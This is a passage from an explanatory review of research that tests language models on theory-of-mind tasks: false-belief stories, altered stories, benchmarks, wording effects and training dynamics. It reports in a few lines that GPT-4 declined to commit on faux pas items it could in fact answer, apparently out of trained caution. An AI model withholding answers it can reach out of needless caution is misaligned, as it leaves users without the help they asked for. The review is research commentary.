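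For Sally-Anne and the Strange Stories, a correct answer earned one point, and two raters gave up to two more points for the explanation. On average, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored above the children on both Sally-Anne tests, but well below them on second-order stories that the researchers had written from scratch. GPT-4 came close to a perfect score on the Strange Stories. It was also the only model to do well on Imposing Memory, which the researchers gave in an unpublished version that was unlikely to be in the model's training data.

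But the children scored low, averaging 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne test and 0.225 on the second-order test. In Wimmer and Perner's study, 86% of six- to nine-year-olds had pointed to the right place in both stories. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the children in their study had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and that a child who gave the right location without a reason got only a third of the marks. A model may therefore have outscored these children partly because it was better at writing explanations.

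Davinci-003, which had solved 93% of Kosinski's first tasks, did poorly on van Duijn and colleagues' tests. They think this is probably because they asked open questions, whereas Kosinski had the model complete sentences. None of the four base models reached the children's average across the tests, even though the researchers gave them the correct Sally-Anne answer before asking them to explain it.

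### Irony, hints and faux pas

By 2024, GPT-4 had caught up with adults on false-belief stories, but not on every test of theory of mind. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers eight kinds of task, GPT-4 outscored people on the false-belief items but scored 75.3% overall, compared with 85.4% for people.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three chat models with 250 adults, about 50 for each of five tests. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. In the hinting test, the reader has to recognise an indirect request, such as a remark about the heat from someone who would like the window open. Another test uses faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone because the speaker does not know something.

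| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people |
| Irony | above people | below | below |
| Hinting | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Strange Stories | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Faux pas | below people | below, nearly zero | above |

Fifteen chats with one model show how consistent it is, but they are not equivalent to testing fifteen people. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also report the criticism that GPT-4's training data probably contained the published tests. Strachan and colleagues had anticipated this and written new items with the same logic for every test that was already public. The models' false-belief scores on the new items were also nearly perfect, so they were unlikely to be repeating memorised answers,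 although they could still have learned the general form of the story.

The faux pas results contradict the pattern in the rest of the table, and the researchers investigated why. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains. Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but it usually replied that there was not enough information to tell what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

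Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might reach the right conclusion but avoid committing to it, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be cautious. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 should still have had trouble if it could not make the inference or rank the possibilities. It answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

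The expected answer in the original test is always that the speaker did not know, so a model that gave this answer regardless of the story would get full marks. This may be how LLaMA2-70B outscored people. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, its advantage proved illusory. The top-scoring model therefore did not have the best understanding of the stories, and GPT-4's low score was mostly due to how it answered.

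### Higher-order beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults on higher-order beliefs in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Hu and colleagues report that models reached human level and that GPT-4 did better than people at the sixth order.

Doing better than people at the sixth order may be weak evidence of how well a model understands people, because six nested beliefs strain a human reader's memory, while a language model has the whole text available as it answers. Hu and colleagues also cite a different result from 2023 work by He and others, in which models did worse with each added order.

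### What a ceiling score shows

Reviews from 2026 still rely mainly on results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations older than the strongest models of late 2026. By 2024, the standard false-belief story already no longer distinguished between models. In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all scored at ceiling on it, but they differed widely on tests of irony and hints.

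A ceiling score shows that a model can answer stories of that kind correctly, which GPT-3 could not do in 2022. How far the result generalizes depends partly on the number of stories. If a model gets 20 independent stories right, its error rate on similar stories could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 stories, the limit is about 7%.

Testing a model on more stories of the same kind can't show how it finds its answers, a problem Hu and colleagues illustrated with the mirror test. Sap and colleagues likewise considered success on their tests necessary for theory of mind but not sufficient. Failure is also hard to interpret, as GPT-4's cautious answers about faux pas show.

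Publishing a test can also make later scores less informative. Kosinski posted his 40 tasks online and invited readers to paste them into ChatGPT. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may use new test items to update their models, which raises the scores without changing how the models work. A perfect score on Kosinski's tasks would therefore be weaker evidence of theory of mind today than it would have been in 2023.

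### Games instead of stories

Some researchers have moved from stories to games, where a player has to anticipate an opponent who reacts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) uses this approach to compare people with models, the newest of which is GPT-5, from August 2025. "Mentalization" here means inferring what others believe and intend in order to guide one's own choices.

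In an inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people each played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from what people earned. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14.2 and 18.5, significantly less than people.

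Those three models earned much more when the researchers had them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's earnings rose to 27.8, matching people's earnings. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent, but the predictions only partly support this. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so something other than accurate prediction must have helped at least those two.

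The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the 184 human participants. However, the conditions favoured the model, because people had three seconds for each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, while GPT-5 received the history of play in its prompt.

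## Do small changes to the story break their performance?

In 2023, small changes to a false-belief story, which researchers call perturbations, could turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. Reasoning models from 2025 handled most of the same changes but still failed on two kinds. The most informative perturbations keep the outline of the classic story but add a fact that lets the character know the truth. A model that only recognises the outline will still give the classic answer, which is now wrong.

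### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of the stories that davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, had passed in Kosinski's first tests. In the original version of one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, giving "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In the original version of the other, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket, giving "basket" a probability of 98%.

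Ullman changed each story in four ways and asked about the same beliefs:

| Story | Change | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | unknown to Sam | chocolate (98%) |
| Popcorn | A friend tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
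| Cat | A glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and the box | box | chest (94%) |
| Cat | The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | box | basket (97%) |
| Cat | Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | box | basket (97%) |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket (99%) |

Two simple rules produce all eight answers: name whatever is on the label, and name the object's first location. The answer about Mark follows the second rule even though Mark had put the cat in the box himself.

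Other endings gave less extreme results. Ullman told GPT-3.5 that Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating. The model assigned a probability of 58% to "popcorn", the right answer, and 36% to "chocolate". In an earlier version of the prompt, an accidental double space before one sentence made "chocolate" the more probable word.

Some altered stories are less clear than others. In the one with the phone call, Mark tells John what happened, but the story still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader might hesitate. The answer that Sam expects chocolate in a bag she has just filled with popcorn is harder to excuse.

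Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be misleading to call it 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned the method. The comparison is strongest if the altered story requires nothing new apart from reasoning about beliefs, and later researchers questioned whether that is true.

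### The same changes to forty stories

Eight stories show that a model can fail, but not how often. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's 40 stories wherever they fitted, which gave 183 questions including the originals. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.)

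The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original unexpected-transfer stories. Its score fell to 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and to 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

The older davinci-002 scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". In all four alterations the character knows where the object really is, so a model that ignored beliefs and always named the real location would get full marks. Davinci-002 may have done well on the altered stories partly because it was worse at the original task, so the difference between the two models does not necessarily show a decline in ability. GPT-4 seems to have learned to name the place where the character left the object, and it did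 so even when that was wrong.

In one example, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. That reason fits the classic version of the story, in which the character is away when the object is moved.

Shapira and colleagues also considered explanations other than a memorised story. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their text may favour surprising endings over duller ones in which the character knows the truth. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant and let a label that the character can't read affect its answer. Either tendency could produce the errors without a memorised story, but neither involves tracking what the character knows.

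### What the models missed

A model could fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't track beliefs, or because it doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) separated these possibilities by adding the missing inferences to the text one at a time. If a model improves when the text states an inference, it was probably failing to make that inference itself.

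In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers collected 20 answers per story for each wording, from GPT-4 and from a chat version of GPT-3.5. They later added the last two wordings in the table to check the explanation for GPT-4's improvement. By then, that version of GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

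| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

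Spelling out the physical fact made no difference. Saying that Anna looked helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. The last two results show that an extra sentence between the label and the question, or any mention of Anna's mind, accounts for only part of the gain.

So GPT-4 mostly failed to infer that a character who sees something knows what it is. Once the text stated this, the model could usually work out the rest, even though the new wording was no closer to Kosinski's original stories. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than superficial pattern matching, but they also pointed out that the missing inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Supplying it removes part of what the test is meant to measure, so the result is good evidence of where GPT-4 went wrong but weaker evidence that it had the underlying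 ability.

### Asking the same thing in six ways

Another way to test robustness is to keep the story and vary the question. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever.

The model has to say what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is, first in its own words and then by choosing between two answers. It also has to list everyone who could answer the question about the breed and, after being given the answer, everyone who knows it. Finally, it has to answer yes or no to whether each person could answer the question and whether each person knows the answer. All six types of question depend on who was present when the dog came up, so a model that keeps track of that should get them all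 right. Under their strictest measure, Kim and colleagues therefore gave credit only if a model answered all six types correctly. They used the term "illusory theory of mind" for models that answer some of the questions correctly but fail others that need the same reasoning.

The rule is demanding because a model that got each type right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 53% of the sets. But people's errors should add up in the same way, so comparing models with people is still useful. All 13 models that Kim and colleagues tested scored far below the graduate students who answered 32 sets.

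Models have since closed most of this gap. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, had an all-or-nothing score of 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for the students. In a 2026 rerun on 174 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The comparison is approximate because the rerun used a language model as the grader. Models still did better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing who knew something. Some remaining errors came from caution, as when GPT-5.5 left someone off a list because the conversation didn't explicitly confirm what he had understood. The benchmark also has faults. In one conversation, Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition, and he later greets Nina as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, but one model reasonably answered that he thinks she does.

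### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Writing altered stories by hand is slow, and the stories soon become public. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the process with ExploreToM, a program that looks for stories that are hard for a particular model.

ExploreToM builds a story from actions such as entering a room, moving an apple or telling someone a secret. A program updates the state of the world and every character's beliefs after each action, so it can generate questions and correct answers without a language model. An action can have a secret witness, or someone present may be too distracted to notice it. One character can therefore be wrong about what another has seen, which doesn't happen in the classic stories.

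The program then searches through possible stories with a method called A\*, which repeatedly extends the partial story *s* with the lowest value of

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*)

Here g(*s*) is the share of questions about *s* that the target model answers correctly, and h(*s*) is lower if random continuations of *s* tend to meet the experimenter's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. If a model answers 80% of the questions about one partial story correctly and 40% about another, and h is the same for both, the program will continue the second story. The search therefore moves towards stories that the model gets wrong.

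Accuracy on stories found this way fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Nested beliefs and elaborate prose don't explain the low scores, because all the questions were first-order and the models received only the bare sequence of actions. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories in which characters moved objects between containers and between rooms. Llama scored 0% on stories in which characters moved objects between containers and which could include secret or distracted witnesses. It scored 18% when those witnesses were not allowed.

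Both figures are the lowest of 18 results per model, one for each combination of allowed actions. GPT-4o scored up to 77% on other combinations, which included private small talk. The search also selected the stories because the model did badly on them. A score of 9% therefore shows that a program can find such stories, but not that GPT-4o would fail on 91% of ordinary ones.

Sclar and colleagues found that models also had trouble keeping track of where things were, which doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. A model that loses track of the apple can't work out who is wrong about its location, even if it understands false beliefs.

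### Alterations that leave the answer alone

If any unfamiliar detail lowered a model's score, the problem would be general fragility, not a particular difficulty with what characters know. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on seven new scenarios, which they altered in up to ten ways, including five taken from Ullman. With variations in the questions, the test had 1,088 items.

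Llama 3 70B, the best of the six models, answered every question about the unaltered stories correctly. It also scored 100% when the researchers added irrelevant details and 93% when they asked about a different character. But it scored only 43% with transparent containers, 25% when the character couldn't understand the label, and 20% when "on" replaced "in". These last three changes affect what the character can see or understand, so we would expect them to hurt a model that relies on the label or the original location.

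The scores for each kind of alteration are rough. They move in steps of 7 to 13 points, which implies that each model answered only about 8 to 14 questions of each kind.

Some of the new alterations require longer chains of inference. In one, Esther's parents give her a gift box with a card that reads that they are sure she will like it. She has told them that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets. The box contains licorice, but Esther should conclude that it contains truffles, even though she hasn't been told this or read it on a label. The six models averaged 38% on stories of this kind.

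Nickel and colleagues also examined where the reasoning went wrong. They annotated each story with what the character believes after every sentence, allowing more than one answer where the text was ambiguous. They then had the models write out this sequence of beliefs before giving a final answer. Correct sequences correlated with correct answers, at between 0.31 and 0.58, and they concluded that most errors began in the intermediate steps. The correlation alone can't prove this, because a confusing story could cause errors in both the steps and the answer.

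Writing out the steps raised the average score from 67% to 90% on unaltered stories, and from 36% to 61% on stories in which a known trickster gives misleading information. But the average fell from 38% to 26% on stories like the one about Esther's gift, and from 33% to 24% when "on" replaced "in".

### Reasoning models and the flower on the chest

Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason. De Haan and colleagues tested four such models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories except Grok 3 mini, which once confused what two characters knew in a second-order story.

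The researchers then wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because the models might have trained on his published ones. They reported scores for seven kinds of alteration, with one story and two questions for each. A fully correct answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

| Model | Five other kinds (out of 10) | Cat-type story, transparent containers (out of 2) | Cat-type story, "on" for "in" (out of 2) |
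|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning helped Claude on the five other kinds. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and writes the label himself, then reads "nike shoes" on it. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would expect shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer. They took this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not do so reliably.

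The story that every model failed goes roughly like this:

> Adu sets a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and then leaves too. Adu comes home and walks into the room. Where will he look for the flower?

The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view and Adu will see it when he comes in. All the models answered that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning summary, Claude wrote that Adu did not know what had happened while he was away and called the story "a classic false belief task", but did not mention that the flower was visible.

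De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, which people do without effort and a language model may not. The results for another of their stories fit this idea. In that story, a shoe box is made of see-through cardboard, and its contents are explicitly described as visible. All four reasoning models correctly answered that Jake would believe the box held toys, or came close. The models may therefore be able to use the fact that an object is visible when they are told so, but fail to infer it from the object's location.

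The flower story is also less clear than Ullman's version, because Adu only enters the room, while Ullman's John looks around it. A reader could take the question to be about where Adu heads first, before he has noticed anything, which would make the chest a defensible answer. The near-total failure was measured on only two stories and four questions, so one ambiguous story makes a large difference.

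### Recognising the test

Claude's remark about a "classic" task raises the possibility that models solve these stories by recognising them. De Haan and colleagues found similar remarks in several reasoning traces, especially for the standard false-belief stories. They doubt that recognition explains the high scores, because it would not explain the improvement on other kinds of theory-of-mind test. Their argument is reasonable for the overall trend, but a model could still rely on recognition for Sally-Anne stories, and in the flower story the remark came with the wrong answer.

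Models probably recognise the task. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that false-belief stories are common in training text. Researchers can avoid contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, by writing new stories, but a model may still recognise the template.

Detecting contamination is difficult when companies keep their training data private. Shapira and colleagues tried to detect it using SocialIQa, which has a public test set and a secret one. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the public questions, they should have done better on those. The researchers found no significant difference, but considered this inconclusive because the models could still have trained on similar examples. Training on test data also doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's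 training included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. GPT-4 scored 43% on the BIG-bench test of reasoning about knowledge and belief, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

Altered stories also lose their value as tests once models can train on them. Ullman declined to provide a program for generating more of them, because a model could train on its output and pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. After training on stories from ExploreToM, a small Llama model improved by 27 points on ToMi, the older set of unexpected-transfer stories. The model may have become better at tracking beliefs or may have just learned more patterns, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. The same doubt applies to the reasoning models of 2025, because Ullman's alterations had been public for more than two years.

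### Are the altered stories a fair test?

People get some of these stories wrong too. Pi and colleagues point out that the adults tested by Strachan and colleagues also did relatively badly on the version with a transparent container. In one condition of *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), people answered only 82% of true-belief questions and 72% of false-belief questions correctly. Sahin and colleagues consider it an open question whether fragility distinguishes models from people.

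As with the standard stories, an occasional error does not prove that a model lacks theory of mind. But human errors do not show that models and people are equally fragile. To establish that, researchers would need to give both the same altered stories and compare how far their scores fall. Neither Nickel and colleagues nor de Haan and colleagues collected human answers to their altered stories. People would probably not fall as far as GPT-4 did in 2023, from 97.5% to 0%, but researchers would still need to test people before calling an alteration trivial for them.

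The other objection is that altered stories also test abilities such as spatial reasoning, and that a model may fail because it lacks those. But a model needs no spatial reasoning to understand that Sam knows what she put in a bag, or that John believes what Mark told him on the phone. GPT-3.5 failed on both, so poor spatial reasoning can't explain all the failures of 2023. The reasoning models of 2025 mostly passed new stories of these two kinds. Their remaining errors involved seeing an object in a room, where the objection is strongest.

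The method that Pi and colleagues used on the transparent container could help show why a model gets the flower story wrong. If the text added that Adu sees the flower on the suitcase as he walks in, a model that had only failed to infer this should change its answer. A model that still named the chest would be following the classic story despite being told what Adu saw.

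## Do models follow the character's belief or the wording of the question?

Open models tested by June 2026 follow both the character's belief and the wording of the question. The better ones are more likely to name an object's original location when the character missed the move, which is correct. But they are also more likely to name it when the question contains the word "thinks", even if the character saw the move. Researchers can separate the two influences by varying the character's belief and the question's wording independently across a set of stories.

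### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote the 192 test items that Kouwenhoven and colleagues later used, which are twelve unexpected-transfer stories in 16 versions each. One story goes roughly like this:

> Sean finishes reading, puts his book in the box and takes a sweater out of the basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for a snack, and while he is out, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean returns and wants to read some more.

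The last sentence is either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the model supplies the next word. In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen.

The researchers also varied which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last. For example, Sean can take out the sweater before he puts the book away, and Anna can move the book "to the basket from the box". Every version mentions each location twice, so a model can't find the answer by picking the location mentioned most often.

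The balancing also keeps a model from scoring above 50% with any other rule that ignores whether Sean saw the move. Each false-belief version has a true-belief partner that has the same final sentence and mentions the locations in the same order, but the right answer is "box" for one and "basket" for the other. A model that always names the last location mentioned will give the same answer to both and get exactly one right. So will a model that always names the first location mentioned, or one that says "box" after "thinks" and "basket" after "goes to get".

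A model that names the original location whenever the character was out during the move would still get full marks. The stories can therefore show that a model uses the information about what Sean saw, but not how it uses it.

Trott and colleagues gave the stories to davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from January 2022, which chose the right location 74.5% of the time. It favoured the original location when the story mentioned that location first, but which location the story mentioned last made no clear difference. An older GPT-3 model of the same size, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got 60.4% right when the researchers took its most probable next word as the answer. The smallest models did no better than chance.

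People scored 82.7%, but this figure depends on whom the researchers counted. They recruited 1,156 people online, and each read one story and typed the missing word. The researchers then asked where the object was at the start and at the end, and excluded the 513 people who got either question wrong. Most of those wrong answers named neither location, which suggests these people weren't paying attention. If the researchers had kept everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two locations, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

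### Forty-one open models

A result from one model may not hold for others, and OpenAI has since withdrawn davinci-002. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 models with public weights from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They compared the false-belief and true-belief stories by the log odds each model assigned to the original location over the new one.

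After a correction for the number of models tested, 14 of the 41 showed a reliable difference, always in the right direction. The average accuracy was 56.4%. The best score was again 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (13B). Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, though the 13B model did better than the 32B one. When the researchers rephrased the task as a question for the instruction-tuned models, the average rose only slightly, from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

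The researchers also tested whether any model's probabilities could account for the effect of belief on people's answers. Let *P* be the probability that a person names the original location in a given story, and *L* the log odds that the language model gives that location in the same story. Let *K* be 1 if the character missed the move and 0 if the character saw it. The researchers fitted an equation of this form to the human answers:

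ln [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bL* + *cK* + terms for the wording, the order of mentions and the story

They then fitted it again without *cK* and compared how well the two versions predicted the answers. The comparison uses the likelihood of each version, which is the probability it gives to the answers that people actually gave:

LR = 2 (ln likelihood with *cK* − ln likelihood without *cK*)

If *L* already captured everything about the character's belief that influenced people's answers, adding *K* would barely improve the fit, and LR would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the 41 models, LR ranged from 123.6 to 195.4. We can therefore predict people's answers much better from a model's log odds and whether the character saw the move than from the log odds alone.

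The probabilities of the most human-like model, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, still explained 26% of the variation in human answers between stories. The test also doesn't show that the models ignore beliefs. A model could respond to what Sean saw and still fail if it preferred some location words over others, because that preference would make its log odds a poor guide to human answers.

Trott and colleagues asked whether people could learn to reason about beliefs from patterns in language alone. Their result suggests that people also draw on something else, such as social experience or an innate ability. But they left out the strongest commercial models because companies don't disclose their training details, and one of those models might account for the human answers.

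### What the word "thinks" does

In the 2022 study, GPT-3 favoured the original location when the wording was "thinks" and the new one when it was "goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern across the 17 open models they tested. Using "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories, where the original location is right, and lowered it on true-belief stories, where it is wrong. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones.

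Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training on text show why. The table shows how often each model named the original location, calculated from their accuracy figures. Each percentage is based on 48 stories. A perfect model would name the original location in 100% of the false-belief stories and 0% of the true-belief ones.

| Model | Last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
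|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | goes to get | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| 1B | thinks | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 7B | goes to get | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 7B | thinks | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 13B | goes to get | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 13B | thinks | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 32B | goes to get | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| 32B | thinks | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

After "thinks", the 13B model correctly named the object's original location in 94% of the false-belief stories, but it also gave that answer, incorrectly, in 81% of the stories in which the character had watched the move. After "goes to get", its answers depended much more clearly on what the character had seen, although it got only 54% of the false-belief stories right.

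The last column also shows that what the character saw affected the 32B model's answers far more than the 7B model's, even though the 32B model made more errors on true-belief stories. The larger model had a stronger general preference for the original location, which lowers its score when the character knows about the move.

Linguists explain the effect of "thinks" by the fact that it is a non-factive verb. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" can be true whether or not Bo went, whereas "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that he did. A speaker who is sure that Bo went would normally say "knows", so "thinks" weakly suggests that the speaker has doubts or believes that Alex is wrong. Similarly, if Sean saw the book go into the basket, we would expect a narrator to say that he *knows* it is there, so "Sean thinks the book is in the" hints that the next word is "box".

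Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose that models learn this association from text in which writers use "think" to mark a difference between a belief and the facts. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found that it did not contain the test stories. But the data may well contain other Sally-Anne-type stories, which would strengthen the association.

The other wording, "Sean goes to get the book from the", also biases the answer. It hints at the book's real location, because a person can only get a book from where it is. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two opposing hints and can't show how much "thinks" alone changes the answer. The researchers recommend testing more verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes".

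### Adding and subtracting "thinks" inside the model

To test whether the association causes the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal values of OLMo 2 7B Instruct as it processed the stories. They recorded these values at the last word of each story, once with "thinks" and once with "goes to get", and averaged the differences. This gave them a list of numbers, called a direction, that represents the change from "goes to get" to "thinks". They could add it to a story that ended with "goes to get", or subtract it from one that ended with "thinks", without changing the text. For each of the twelve stories, they calculated the direction from the other eleven, so it could not contain the story's own answer.

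The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the direction to "goes to get" stories raised accuracy when the character had a false belief and lowered it when the character had a true one. Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the opposite effect. This is what we would expect if the direction pushes the model towards the original location. However, adding the direction to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because doubling the effect disrupted the model.

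The experiment shows that the internal difference between the two wordings can change the answer. It's less clear whether this difference represents the meaning of "thinks", because one sentence also describes an action and ends in "from the", while the other ends in "in the". The researchers also deferred testing whether the same intervention changes answers to plain questions about the facts.

### When the ability appears in training

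Along with the finished models, the makers of OLMo 2 and Pythia published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used them to track performance on the 192 stories as training progressed.

Models needed both size and training data to rise above chance on false-belief stories. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, all stayed near chance, even the one with 12 billion parameters. So did OLMo 2 1B, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, trained on 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens, improved, and they did so late in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B learned grammar much earlier. It passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to settle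 above chance on false-belief stories.

Near the end of its main training, the 13B model suddenly improved on false-belief stories with "goes to get" and suddenly got worse on true-belief stories with "thinks". A new preference for the original location could explain both changes, because that answer is correct in the first kind of story and wrong in the second. So part of the model's apparent new ability to handle false beliefs may be this preference.

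Across the 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions did better than base models on false-belief stories with "goes to get", which made the wording effect smaller. Reasoning versions did worse on those stories and on true-belief stories, which made it larger. However, only the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families included reasoning versions. A completion test also doesn't let a model write a chain of thought before answering, so the result shows only how reasoning training changes a model's immediate answer.

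### The character who always knows

Rivière and colleagues then asked about Anna, the other character in Sean's story. Anna moved the book to the basket herself, so the right completion of "Anna thinks the book is in the" is "basket", whatever Sean saw. Ullman had asked GPT-3.5 a similar question about Mark, who moves the cat, and the model gave the cat's original location.

OLMo 2 13B made the same mistake. When the sentence contained "thinks", it gave the original location the higher probability on average. It also gave that location a higher probability when Sean had missed the move than when he had seen it, although Sean's ignorance has nothing to do with what Anna believes. The researchers estimated that the wording changed the odds by a factor of about nine, and the other character's belief by a factor of about two and a half.

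To check whether the model could follow the story, the researchers also asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who first put it away and who moved it. The model did well on the location questions, which it learned to answer earlier than the false-belief questions. It also correctly named Anna as the person who moved the book, but it tended to name her as the person who first put the book in the box, when that was Sean. Since it favoured Anna's name for both questions, its correct answer to one is weak evidence that it knew who did what.

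OLMo 2 13B often gave the right place for Sean's belief but the wrong name for the person who had put the book there. This makes it harder to conclude that the model tracks beliefs, because working out what Sean believes requires connecting him with the place where he left the book. The model's answers could come from a general signal that someone in the story is mistaken, without a record of who.

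### A shortcut or ordinary pragmatics?

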